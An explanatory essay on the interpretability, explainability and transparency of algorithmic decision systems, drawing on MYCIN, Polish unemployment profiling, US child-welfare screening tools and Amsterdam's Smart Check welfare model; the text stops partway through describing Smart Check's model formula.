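# Interpretability, explainability and transparency of algorithmic systems, and the limits of the black-box problem

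## Interpretability, explainability, transparency and the black box

Banks, hospitals, insurers and public offices use computer programs to score, rank or classify the people they deal with. Some of these programs apply a short list of rules that a person wrote. Others apply a statistical model, whose settings a computer worked out from past records. In both cases, someone usually wants to know more than the result, and may be asking for any of three things that are easy to confuse. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand, from the model itself, how it turns inputs into outputs. Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for a particular output in terms its audience understands, often by using a separate method afterwards. Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system and its use to the people entitled to them: that the system exists, what it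 is for, which data and rules it runs on, how it performed in tests, and who is in charge of it.

A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how or why it produced its output. Many writers treat opacity as a technical matter and speak of a black box, a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are not. The black-box problem is the claim that the central difficulty with algorithmic systems is that nobody can understand those workings. If the claim is right, simpler models or better methods of explanation should remove most of the difficulty; otherwise, much of it will remain.

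### Who asks for what

Engineers mostly ask for interpretability, because they have to find faults that test scores don't reveal. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traces this demand to a gap between the metric engineers use to train and test a model and what people want from it in use. One of his examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. The prediction matched the records because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have withdrawn the extra treatment and made the prediction false. Measuring accuracy on the old records could not have revealed this fault, but an engineer who saw how the model used asthma could have caught it.

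Doctors, caseworkers and loan officers who use decision support, in which a system recommends and a person formally decides, have a narrower need. They want an explanation of the particular recommendation they receive. Lipton compares their situation to that of a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser names a conference without giving reasons, the student cannot combine the advice with what she already knows.

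People affected by a decision also want a reason, but one they can use. Lipton says that an explanation meant to help someone contest a decision must rest on statements that could turn out to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do.

Regulators mainly ask for transparency, but they mean something different by it than engineers do. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared the two usages in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. They found that researchers who build explanation tools tend to treat transparency as a property of the algorithm and as a goal in itself. European law treats it as a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable. An engineer can therefore fully meet the engineering standard without giving the regulator the information it wanted. The deployer, the organisation that puts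 a system to use, is between the two because it needs information from the developer and has a duty to inform everyone else.

### One loan, three lenders

An invented example shows how much the demands can differ. A bank uses a points rule to decide on small loans. An applicant gets 30 points for three years or more in the same job, 25 for two years without a missed payment, 20 if her debts are less than a third of her yearly income, and 15 if her account is at least five years old. The bank lends to applicants who score at least 50. An applicant with two years in her job, a clean payment record, low debts and a new account scores 45, so the bank refuses her.

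Any clerk could work this out by hand, so the rule is fully interpretable. The bank could explain the refusal in one line by telling her that she is five points short and that another year in the same job would bring her 30. But suppose the bank keeps the rule secret and sends her only the word "refused". She then knows as little as she would if the bank had used the most complicated model in existence, although the obstacle is secrecy and not a technical one.

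A second bank uses a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple weighted sums, with weights that a computer adjusts during training. This bank publishes everything, including the weights, the training data, the test results and the name of the manager in charge. A researcher can rerun the application and confirm the refusal, or feed in thousands of made-up applicants to check whether the network treats men and women alike. These checks are useful, but nobody can find the reason for the refusal by reading several million weights, and the applicant still does not know what she would have to change to be approved.

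The third bank keeps its complex model secret and attaches a sentence to each refusal, such as "Your account is too new." The applicant understands the sentence, but a separate program wrote it, and she cannot judge its faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output. Her postcode may have led to the refusal, and the program may have cited the account's age because it was the most presentable factor. Lipton warns that builders who tune explanations to please an audience may end up with plausible but misleading ones. He adds that people also give such explanations, and cites college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often hidden racial or gender discrimination.

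The black-box complaint fits the published neural network well, the third bank's model in part, and the secret points rule not at all, although the applicant assessed by the secret rule is the least informed of the three applicants.

### The same words in other hands

Authors use these words in different and sometimes contradictory ways. Lipton starts from the observation that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning. He divides the field into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which is an account produced afterwards by a method other than the model's own computation. His "transparency" is interpretability as defined above. It does not depend on disclosure, so a secret points rule is transparent in his sense.

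He then divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step of its calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution, but Lipton reported no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. The four-line loan rule is simulatable, but a 4,000-line rule of the same kind is not, even though each line is just as easy to read. Lipton concludes that linear models and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules. Interpreting the weights of a decomposable model one at a time can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight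 on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so that weight alone does not show how vaccination affects the risk.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and considers what remains opaque to skilled people with full access. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency, each of which such people may have or lack. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on a particular machine with particular data.

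The loan rule shows why the last of these matters. An applicant with four years in her job and low debts has exactly 50 points and should get her loan. If a clerk left her income blank and the program treats a blank as zero, her debts no longer come to less than a third of her income, her score drops to 30, and the bank refuses her. Everyone at the bank may know the rule by heart and still be unable to explain the refusal. Creel's real cases are similar. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran one model through two standard software packages and found coding errors that other users had not noticed. Scores that predict reoffending often count earlier arrests, and if police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the distortion is in the data and can't be seen by reading the algorithm or the code.

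Creel argues that each kind of knowledge can exist without the others, and neural networks support this. An engineer can know how the training procedure works and, at least in a smaller network, trace every unit's response to a given input without knowing what rule the trained network follows or how much each unit contributed. The researcher with the second bank's published weights is in this position. "Opening the black box" can therefore mean several different tasks, and a person who asks for it may get the wrong kind of access.

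In *Defining the transparency, explainability, and interpretability of algorithms*, Tomova, Gilthorpe and colleagues at Leeds propose a more demanding definition of interpretability. They call a model transparent when people know what is in it, explainable when people can give a technical account of how it computes an output, and interpretable only when people can tell why it works as it does. Interpretability therefore requires knowledge of the context and of the causal relations among the variables, and each property presupposes the one before. A published loan rule would be transparent and explainable, but it would not be interpretable until someone knew why three years in a job should have any bearing on repayment. The proposal addresses a common error, reading a weight in a prediction model as a cause. However, few working systems would meet this definition of interpretability, and the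 engineers who use the word most could no longer use it in their own sense.

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, rejects the ladder. She treats explanation as a form of communication. People explain what they did without giving anyone access to their neurons, and the listener is satisfied if the account lets her respond, object or ask further. A machine's explanation can work in the same way, even when it draws on information different from what the machine used. This is hard to fault as a description of how people explain themselves, but such an explanation can mislead someone who acts on it. The third bank's applicant can wait until her account is five years old, apply again, and fail again because of her postcode. She could understand the explanation and object to it, but it was of no use to her because it was not faithful to how the system made its decision.

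Researchers also use "explainable" in different senses. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that neural networks are explainable however complex they become, because a longer explanation is still an explanation. In their view, complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and interpretation means turning it into one that people understand better. Gyevnar and colleagues call a simple linear formula interpretable but not explainable until a tool describes its weights in words a layperson can understand. The two accounts can therefore disagree about whether a model is explainable while agreeing on every fact about it.

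### Where opacity comes from

Opacity can also be classified by its source. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, names three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, many people's lack of technical training, and machine learning's optimisation across far more dimensions than human reasoning can handle. Only the last is the technical black box. The first bank's applicant is hindered by secrecy, while the second bank's applicant is hindered by her lack of training and by complexity that would defeat an expert as well. Larsson (2022), in *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, draws on research into literacy in general to widen the second category beyond the ability to read code. He also treats transparency as a form of governance that involves legally balancing the public's need to supervise against security and competition.

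The division matters because the remedies differ. Cofone compared them in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* in June 2026. Where a system is too complex for a full account, its makers can still disclose what data went into it, how they tested it and how often it errs. Where people lack training, an expert can interpret for them. Where an organisation chooses to withhold information, someone has to examine whether its reasons are justified. Cofone thinks secrecy is the most consequential of the three. His main case is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after a hospital stay.

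The company described nH Predict as a support tool, but reporters at the news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the tool's predictions. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool came into use. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit say that about nine in ten appealed denials were reversed, but that fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The reversal rate is not a reliable estimate of the tool's overall error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. These figures still support Cofone's point, since nobody needed to look inside the model to learn them, and inspecting it could not have revealed the 1 percent target, which was a management decision. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered the company to hand over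 policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on its internal AI review board.

### MYCIN: a readable system that nobody used

If complexity were the main obstacle, a system without it ought to be easy to understand. The classic test is MYCIN, an expert system that a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s. Expert systems hold specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules, and MYCIN used its rules to advise doctors on antibiotics, at first for blood infections and later also for meningitis. One of its rules is roughly that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The number, called a certainty factor, measures how strongly the conditions would support the conclusion if they were definitely true. The program worked backwards from what it needed to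 establish. To identify an organism, it took the rules about identity, turned their unresolved conditions into new goals, and asked the doctor questions along the way.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how a doctor could question the program. When the program asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. The program then printed the rule it was trying to apply, separating the conditions already established (the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) from the one still open, that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. If that was also true, the organism probably belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed the broader goal, which was to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW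 to see how the program had established a fact. For the point about oxygen, it gave the number of the rule and its certainty factors. For the Gram stain, it replied that the doctor had entered the result at question 11.

The program drew these replies from a stored record of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried. They were faithful by construction because the program displayed the same rules it had run.

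They were also limited, as Clancey reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* after trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The rule omits this reason, so the program could cite the rule but not justify it. It also could not explain why it considered one hypothesis before another, since the order often depended only on the order in which someone had entered the rules. Clancey adds that doctors frequently cannot justify the rules they follow either. Each of MYCIN's rules was easy to read by Lipton's tests, but the program was not interpretable by the standard of Tomova and colleagues, because it lacked knowledge of causes.

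MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists in *An Evaluation of MYCIN’s Advice*, published by Yu, Fagan and colleagues in 1979. The study collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult cases of meningitis: MYCIN's, those of five specialists on the Stanford faculty and three less senior doctors or students, and the treatment the patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all of them without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 65 percent of their ratings. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent, with a range from 42.5 to 62.5, and the medical student scored 30. MYCIN also never failed to cover a treatable organism that turned out to be the cause. With only ten cases, the gap between MYCIN and the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, too small to show that MYCIN was better. The prescribers also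 had no time limit, a condition that no ward offers.

In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, MYCIN's developers explain that the program took too much of a doctor's time to go into routine use. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the shared machine was busy, the program paused between questions. The developers estimated that a whole consultation under heavy load "could have required as long as 30 minutes or an hour", which they judged plainly unacceptable. They also doubted that doctors felt any need for help, since most seemed content with the way they chose antibiotics. Money to extend the rules was hard to find, two of the project's infectious-disease experts were leaving, and the developers had become more interested in new designs.

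*Major Lessons from This Work* records that MYCIN's designers intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, and that they retired its knowledge base in 1978. Doctors on the wards therefore never had the chance to reject it, and the case is evidence only of what well-informed designers expected of doctors, which is weaker than evidence of what doctors did. It still poses a problem for the view that explanation is the key to acceptance, which the designers themselves had held with some conviction. In 1980 they surveyed doctors, who rated the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for an advice-giving program, a requirement MYCIN had met for years (Teach and Shortliffe, *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*).

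MYCIN's successor, ONCOCIN, offers a rough comparison. It advised on chemotherapy and went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Before building it, the team studied how information moved through the clinic. A session took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, and the doctor could accept or change the recommendation on the spot. The time a session took can't fully explain why ONCOCIN was adopted, because the two programs differed in many other ways. Chemotherapy at the clinic followed written protocols, which are easier to turn into rules than a specialist's judgement, and cancer doctors had helped with the design. But the developers chose chemotherapy partly because it suited the practical limits that had stopped MYCIN, and the first thing they changed was how much of the doctor's time the program required.

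### Deferring to a system, and answering for it

MYCIN's developers feared that doctors would ignore good advice. The opposite failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Cofone describes one way this can happen, when a person overseeing a decision defers to a technical authority she cannot evaluate.

Automation bias is a feature of a person's judgement, and it is easy to misdiagnose from a low override rate, the share of decisions in which the person departs from the system's recommendation. Suppose a loan officer confirms 99 of every 100 recommendations. She may trust the system too much, she may have checked each file and found the system right, or she may have two minutes per file and a manager who questions every override. The staff who worked with nH Predict had a numerical target for agreement, so calling their agreement a bias would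 blame their psychology for what they had been instructed to do. Distinguishing these situations requires knowing how the person fared on cases where the system was wrong, the time budget (the time that workload and rules leave for one decision), and the other working conditions: staffing, targets, incentives, training, software, and what happens to people who disagree.

Training or a better explanation may help someone who trusts the system too much, but will do little for someone who has only two minutes per file.

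The word "responsible" also has several meanings, as the case of the applicant who lost her loan to a blank field shows. Several people share causal responsibility, since the clerk left the field empty, the programmer let a blank count as zero, and the loan officer confirmed the refusal. Responsibility can also mean the duties of a role. If the credit manager was supposed to check the data's quality and didn't, he failed in his role whether or not anyone was harmed. Answerability means owing others reasons for a decision, so someone must be able to tell the applicant why she was refused. An officer who can only say that the computer refused the loan may hold the formal power to decide, but she cannot give those reasons. Legal liability determines who must pay or put things right, and it may fall on the bank as an organisation even if no employee broke a rule. Whether anyone also deserves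 moral blame depends on further conditions, such as what that person knew and could control.

A system can satisfy one of these senses without satisfying the others. Gyevnar and colleagues note that causation in science is descriptive, while the law narrows it by legal norms, so not every scientific cause is a legal one. They also distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives its user good reason to accept an output, from an accountable one, which lets people assign blame when the output is wrong. For example, a bank could run a thoroughly tested model that no one in particular is responsible for, or a crude rule whose named owner explains every refusal in person.

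Examining a case therefore requires asking several questions, whether or not the model is a black box. Did people ask to understand how the model works, to get a reason for one output, or to learn the facts about the system and its use? What did they receive, and was it what they had asked for? How much time did the person using the system have for each decision, and did she have the authority, training and support to depart from the recommendation? When the outcome was wrong, who owed the affected person an answer, and did that person get one?

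## Polish job centres: a simple scoring rule that staff rarely overruled

Between 2014 and 2019, every public job centre in Poland used the same program to sort unemployed people into three groups entitled to different help. Like the loan rule described above, the program gave points for answers to a questionnaire, and anyone who knew the points could have checked its arithmetic by hand. It was decision support, because a counsellor had the final word, yet counsellors changed fewer than 4 percent of its results. Complexity can't explain this, since the rule was so simple. Secrecy might, because the labour ministry hid the points for the first two years, but counsellors still did not routinely correct the program three years after a court had ruled that the points were public information.

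### From 24 answers to a profile

The ministry introduced the tool when job centres were short of money and staff. In 2011, fewer than 13 percent of registered unemployed people received training, a subsidised job or similar help, while around 90 percent of the unemployed belonged to groups with legal priority. The ministry could not tell job centres whom to choose, because the centres belonged to local governments. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, reconstructed the tool's development from internal documents and interviews with twelve participants. They found that officials saw it as a way to regain control over who received help and to cope with the lack of funds.

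The program took eight answers from the registration record, including age, sex, education and time out of work. A counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview, choosing from fixed options. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects of finding a job. The program then formed two sums, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", multiplied them by coefficients, and compared the result with two cut-offs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* gives the cut-offs in plain points. Up to 22 points put a person in the first profile, 23 to 59 in the second, and 60 or more, up to the maximum of 155, in the third.

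An invented jobseeker is 52 (5 points), has only a lower-secondary education (8), has been out of work for more than two years (6), lives in a remote village (5) and is a woman (1). With these 25 points, she cannot be placed in the first profile, whatever else she says. She tells the counsellor that she registered to get health insurance (4), that she would not have registered if she had other cover (4), and that she has no chance of work unless the job centre finds it for her (7). She has not prepared a CV in the past month (4). When asked how soon she could start a job, she says it depends on who can look after her mother, and the counsellor ticks "I'm not able to tell" (8). If her remaining answers add 9 points, she has 61 and falls into the third profile. If the counsellor had ticked "Immediately" (0), she would have had 53 and been in the second. The coefficients would change these totals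 somewhat, but a single tick could still move someone across a cut-off.

Each profile gave access to different help. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range, including training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and money to start a business, but they could lose all their entitlements if they refused to cooperate. Those in the first profile mainly got help finding vacancies, with other services available in "justified" cases. The law excluded people in the third profile from the regular programmes and offered them special programmes and outsourced services instead, but few job centres provided any. They had no duty to look for work and kept their free health insurance, and some may well have preferred this. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that the lack of help affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, puts 2 percent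 of the unemployed in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

These proportions were partly planned. Staff from the ministry and eight job centres agreed on the questions and the first version of the points through discussion, without statistically analysing who went on to find work. A statistician then used pilot data to adjust the formula so that about 20 percent of people would fall into the first profile, 60 percent into the second and 20 percent into the third. The ministry later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 percent, and expected this to move more than a tenth of the unemployed to a different profile. The formula is interpretable, but 60 points meant almost no help because of the group sizes the ministry had chosen in advance, not because of the jobseeker's prospects.

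### Secrecy and two court rulings

Deliberate secrecy is the only one of Burrell's three sources of opacity that fits this tool. The ministry argued that jobseekers would cheat if they knew the scoring. It advised counsellors to hide the answer options, so jobseekers heard questions that sounded open-ended and could not see what the counsellor ticked. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) quotes a man who did not know which profile he had and asked the interviewer what the profiles were. There was no procedure for appealing against a profile.

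An online journal, *Dziennik Internautów*, published the leaked questionnaire and staff manual in 2014. The following year the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, asked the ministry for the algorithm and went to court when it refused. On 5 April 2016 an administrative court ruled that the algorithm was public information, and the scoring rules came out afterwards. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that even after this disclosure, two researchers, Kuziemski and Misuraca, mistook the list of points for artificial intelligence in a 2020 article.

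The second ruling came in 2018, after Poland's Human Rights Commissioner had asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the profiling law. The Tribunal found the law unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation, not a statute passed by parliament, specified which personal data the tool could use. The ruling had little to do with how the formula worked. The Supreme Audit Office, which reviews public spending, called the exclusion of people in the third profile discriminatory and concluded that the lack of support helped to keep them unemployed. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

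### Why counsellors let the result stand

Published figures on how often counsellors changed a profile differ, but they probably don't conflict. The lowest is 0.58 percent, from ministry data on the first months of profiling. *Poland*, an article from AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, puts the rate at just under one in 100. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), report that staff accepted 99.4 percent of profiles in the first half-year and that corrections probably became more frequent later. The figure of "below 4 percent" comes from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, who also drew on ministry reports covering 2015 and most of 2016.

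Counsellors rarely overruled the tool even though they did not think highly of it, which counts against automation bias as the explanation. According to AlgorithmWatch, a government evaluation found that 44 percent of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that earlier research on human oversight concentrated on limits of individual judgement, such as automation bias, and neglected the setting people work in. Her mixed-methods study of the Polish tool identifies four groups of factors that shaped oversight: policy, organisation, professional role and technology.

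The ministry wanted uniform decisions across the country, which conflicted with leaving the final decision to individual counsellors. In practice, it resolved this conflict by making recommendations harder to change than to accept. Counsellors could accept a recommendation without giving a reason, but to change one they had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the system recorded all changes. Some staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

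A counsellor who disagreed with a profile also had little to support her view. The ministry's regulation listed fifteen factors to consider, such as "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", but did not say how much each should count or where one profile ended and the next began. Only the program defined the profiles precisely, so a counsellor could believe that a person needed help and still be unable to show that the second profile was the correct one.

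Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and the reform added profiling to counsellors' duties without adding staff. Soon after the launch, counsellors at one job centre interviewed 60 to 70 people a day, at roughly seven minutes each. The national average that December was 5.2 minutes. In that time a counsellor had to ask the questions, explain the confusing ones and record the answers, often in a room shared with colleagues. Writing a justification took additional time.

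How counsellors saw their job also mattered. Many believed that people in the third profile had registered only for the health insurance and did not want work. One told the researchers that she regarded this profile as "a big plus", because she did not have to take care of the people in it and had more time for those she could help. Some job centres saw people in this profile only twice a year. Job centres also received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, if more of the people they helped found work. This gave them a reason to focus on the most promising candidates. Someone the program wrongly put in the third profile could lose access to training, while the counsellor had less work to do.

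The override rate understates how much counsellors influenced the results, because they could change the answers instead of the profile. Sometimes they had to, because the question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, and neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose only problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" for those with poor hygiene. Another strategy was to keep asking until the person mentioned a problem on the list, such as bad health. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile regardless of the score. Others skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. Niklas also found clerks who adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker wanted, while many of their colleagues left the decision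 to the computer.

These adjustments may help explain a puzzling survey. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one staff member at each of 190 job centres what they did when a result seemed wrong. Eighteen percent said they always corrected it and 40 percent that they usually did, while 24 percent usually left it alone and 9 percent never corrected it. Yet staff changed few profiles overall, so if most of them did correct most results they disagreed with, few results can have seemed wrong to them. That is plausible if they had already steered the answers towards the profile they had in mind. But staff may also have overstated how often they made corrections, or seldom asked themselves during five-minute interviews with jobseekers whether a result was right, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

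### What publishing the formula could change

Once the points were public, critics could object to specific rules. Women started one point behind men, and people scored worse for saying they had registered to get health insurance, to which they were legally entitled. The questionnaire also treated willingness to work without a contract as a sign of readiness for the labour market, although the Polish Labour Code requires a written contract. Some jobseekers used the published rules to understand their results, and others used them to game the interview, as the ministry had predicted.

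The invented jobseeker would have gained less, because she could not have checked her score without knowing which answers the counsellor had ticked, and the published formula did not show them. Even if she had discovered that "I'm not able to tell" was a poor record of what she had said about her mother, she would have had no appeal procedure. Counsellors had to give written reasons only when they departed from the program's recommendation, and they wrote those reasons for the ministry. The counsellor was formally in charge of the decision, but neither she nor the ministry had to answer to the jobseeker for it.

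The formula also did not show where the cut-offs came from. The 20-60-20 target was a management decision, like UnitedHealth's 1 percent target, and researchers learned about it from the ministry's internal reports. Disclosing those reports earlier might have started a public argument about how many people deserved help, which the ministry avoided by building the answer into a formula.

Publication did not change the counsellors' caseloads, the green warning or the duty to justify departures. In the 2019 survey, three years after the court's judgment, a third of the respondents still usually or always let stand results that they thought were wrong. Nobody ran the same survey before the judgment, so publication may have had some effect. But these respondents were accepting results they already disagreed with, so they did not need to understand the tool better in order to disagree with it.

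### Child-welfare hotlines, where staff did depart from the score

Staff at two American child-welfare agencies behaved quite differently. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners answer a hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect and recommend whether the county should investigate, or "screen in", each report. Since August 2016 they have used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The first version used public records to predict whether a child would be reported again or placed in care within two years, and showed a score from 1 to 20. If the score for placement risk reached 18, the program labelled the report a "mandatory" screen-in, which only a supervisor could override.

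A software fault created an experiment that would have been unethical to plan. For more than a year, database queries returned zeros for facts that the county's records did contain, so staff sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these scores with recalculated ones, using 11,802 reports on which staff were free to decide. The tool clearly influenced staff. Before it arrived, they screened in 58 percent of the cases that the recalculated scores would have made mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71 percent. But they did not follow it blindly. They screened in 66 percent of the reports it displayed as mandatory, and only 57 percent of those it displayed as mandatory by mistake.

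Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in nearly 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigations suggest that they were right to do so, since social workers provided services in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases in that range.

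The results for overstated scores are less impressive. The difference was a modest nine percentage points, and most of the families whom the program had wrongly flagged still faced an investigation, although some may have needed one for reasons outside the score. The study also does not show that anyone recognised a wrong score. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, note that call screeners did not know about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the correct records, so they could reach a sound decision without working out what had happened to the score.

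They did this without any explanation, because the tool displayed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider what might have happened if the screen had also listed the inputs. Someone might have noticed the false zeros, but staff might also have trusted the list, stopped checking the original records and so missed more of the errors.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared staff decisions in the same county between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had investigated every report that scored 15 or more. The score alone would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool screened in 61.8 and 52.8 percent, a gap of 9 points. A threshold of 15 produces almost the widest gap of any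 they tried, so most other thresholds would show a smaller improvement, but staff had the smaller gap at every threshold from 10 upwards. Supervisors overrode the "mandatory" label for 21 percent of the children who received it. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figure of 66 percent implies a higher override rate, about a third, but they covered a shorter period and used the scores that staff saw, while Cheng and colleagues counted individual children and used corrected scores.

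In Douglas County, Colorado, a team of caseworkers discusses each report. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 recorded meetings that covered 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned teams to see a risk score or not, and showed the score only after a team's first discussion. The researchers found no association between the score and the final decision, and only two cases in which a team changed its mind because of a high score. Caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own judgement, called those in the middle of the scale "useless", and explained away those that contradicted them. The study could have missed a weak influence, because the sample was small and came from one county shortly after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were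 recording them.

These caseworkers were independent of the tool, but that does not show that they oversaw it well. They often dismissed a score based on guesses about how the model worked, and some of the guesses were wrong. Several assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. A plain list of the model's inputs would have corrected this mistake, which is a point in favour of explanation. We don't know whether it would also have improved the decisions, because the study did not test whether the caseworkers or the scores were right more often.

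Having to justify departures does not by itself explain why Polish counsellors departed from recommendations so much less often than staff in Allegheny. Overriding a mandatory screen-in there required a supervisor's approval and documented reasons, which is at least as great an obstacle as typing a justification, yet staff did it for a fifth of the children concerned. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the Polish figure covers all recommendations and the Allegheny figure covers only the most urgent. But the gap is wide, and several differences in the work could explain it.

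Time may help explain why Polish counsellors rarely overruled the tool. Their interviews took about five minutes, whereas an Allegheny screener spent 25 to 35 minutes on a call and its report, and a Douglas County team spent an average of 12 minutes on a report. The consequences of a mistake also differed. A hotline worker who wrongly accepts a low score may leave a child in danger, whereas a Polish counsellor who accepted a wrong third profile had one fewer person to see regularly. Experience may matter too, but the evidence is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that staff caught errors because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova later found that newer screeners followed the scores more closely than senior ones, but found no evidence that experience helped screeners compensate for the faulty scores.

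The order of the work may be the most important difference, though no study has tested this by changing the order. In both American counties, staff gathered information and formed a view before they looked at the score. They had also read the report itself, which the model did not use, so they could accept that a family's history carried a high risk and still decide that this report did not justify an investigation. A Polish counsellor spent most of the interview filling in the questionnaire, so by the time a profile appeared, most of what she knew about the person was already in the answers that the program had scored.

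## Amsterdam's Smart Check: an open and interpretable model that was shelved

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored applications for welfare benefits and picked out those that seemed to need investigation. The city chose a type of model that people can read, described it in a public register, consulted welfare recipients, and gave journalists the code when they asked for it. The Polish ministry, by contrast, released its formula only after losing in court. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The city then abandoned it because it had neither reduced the number of investigations nor treated groups of applicants equally.

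When someone applies for benefits in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator interviewed for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people, and find more of the applications with serious errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. People who receive too much have to pay it back, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), preventing such debts mattered more to the city than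 catching as many fraudsters as possible.

Officials also wanted to avoid repeating the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### How the model arrives at a score

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a type of model first implemented by Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, a software package from Microsoft. Its formula is a sum:

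g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if an application deserves investigation and 0 if it doesn't, so E[y] is the estimated probability that it does. The starting value β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that assigns a number to every value of one feature, such as the applicant's assets. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a combination of two features, and a model normally has only a few of these. The function g converts the probability p to a scale on which the numbers can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes this is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

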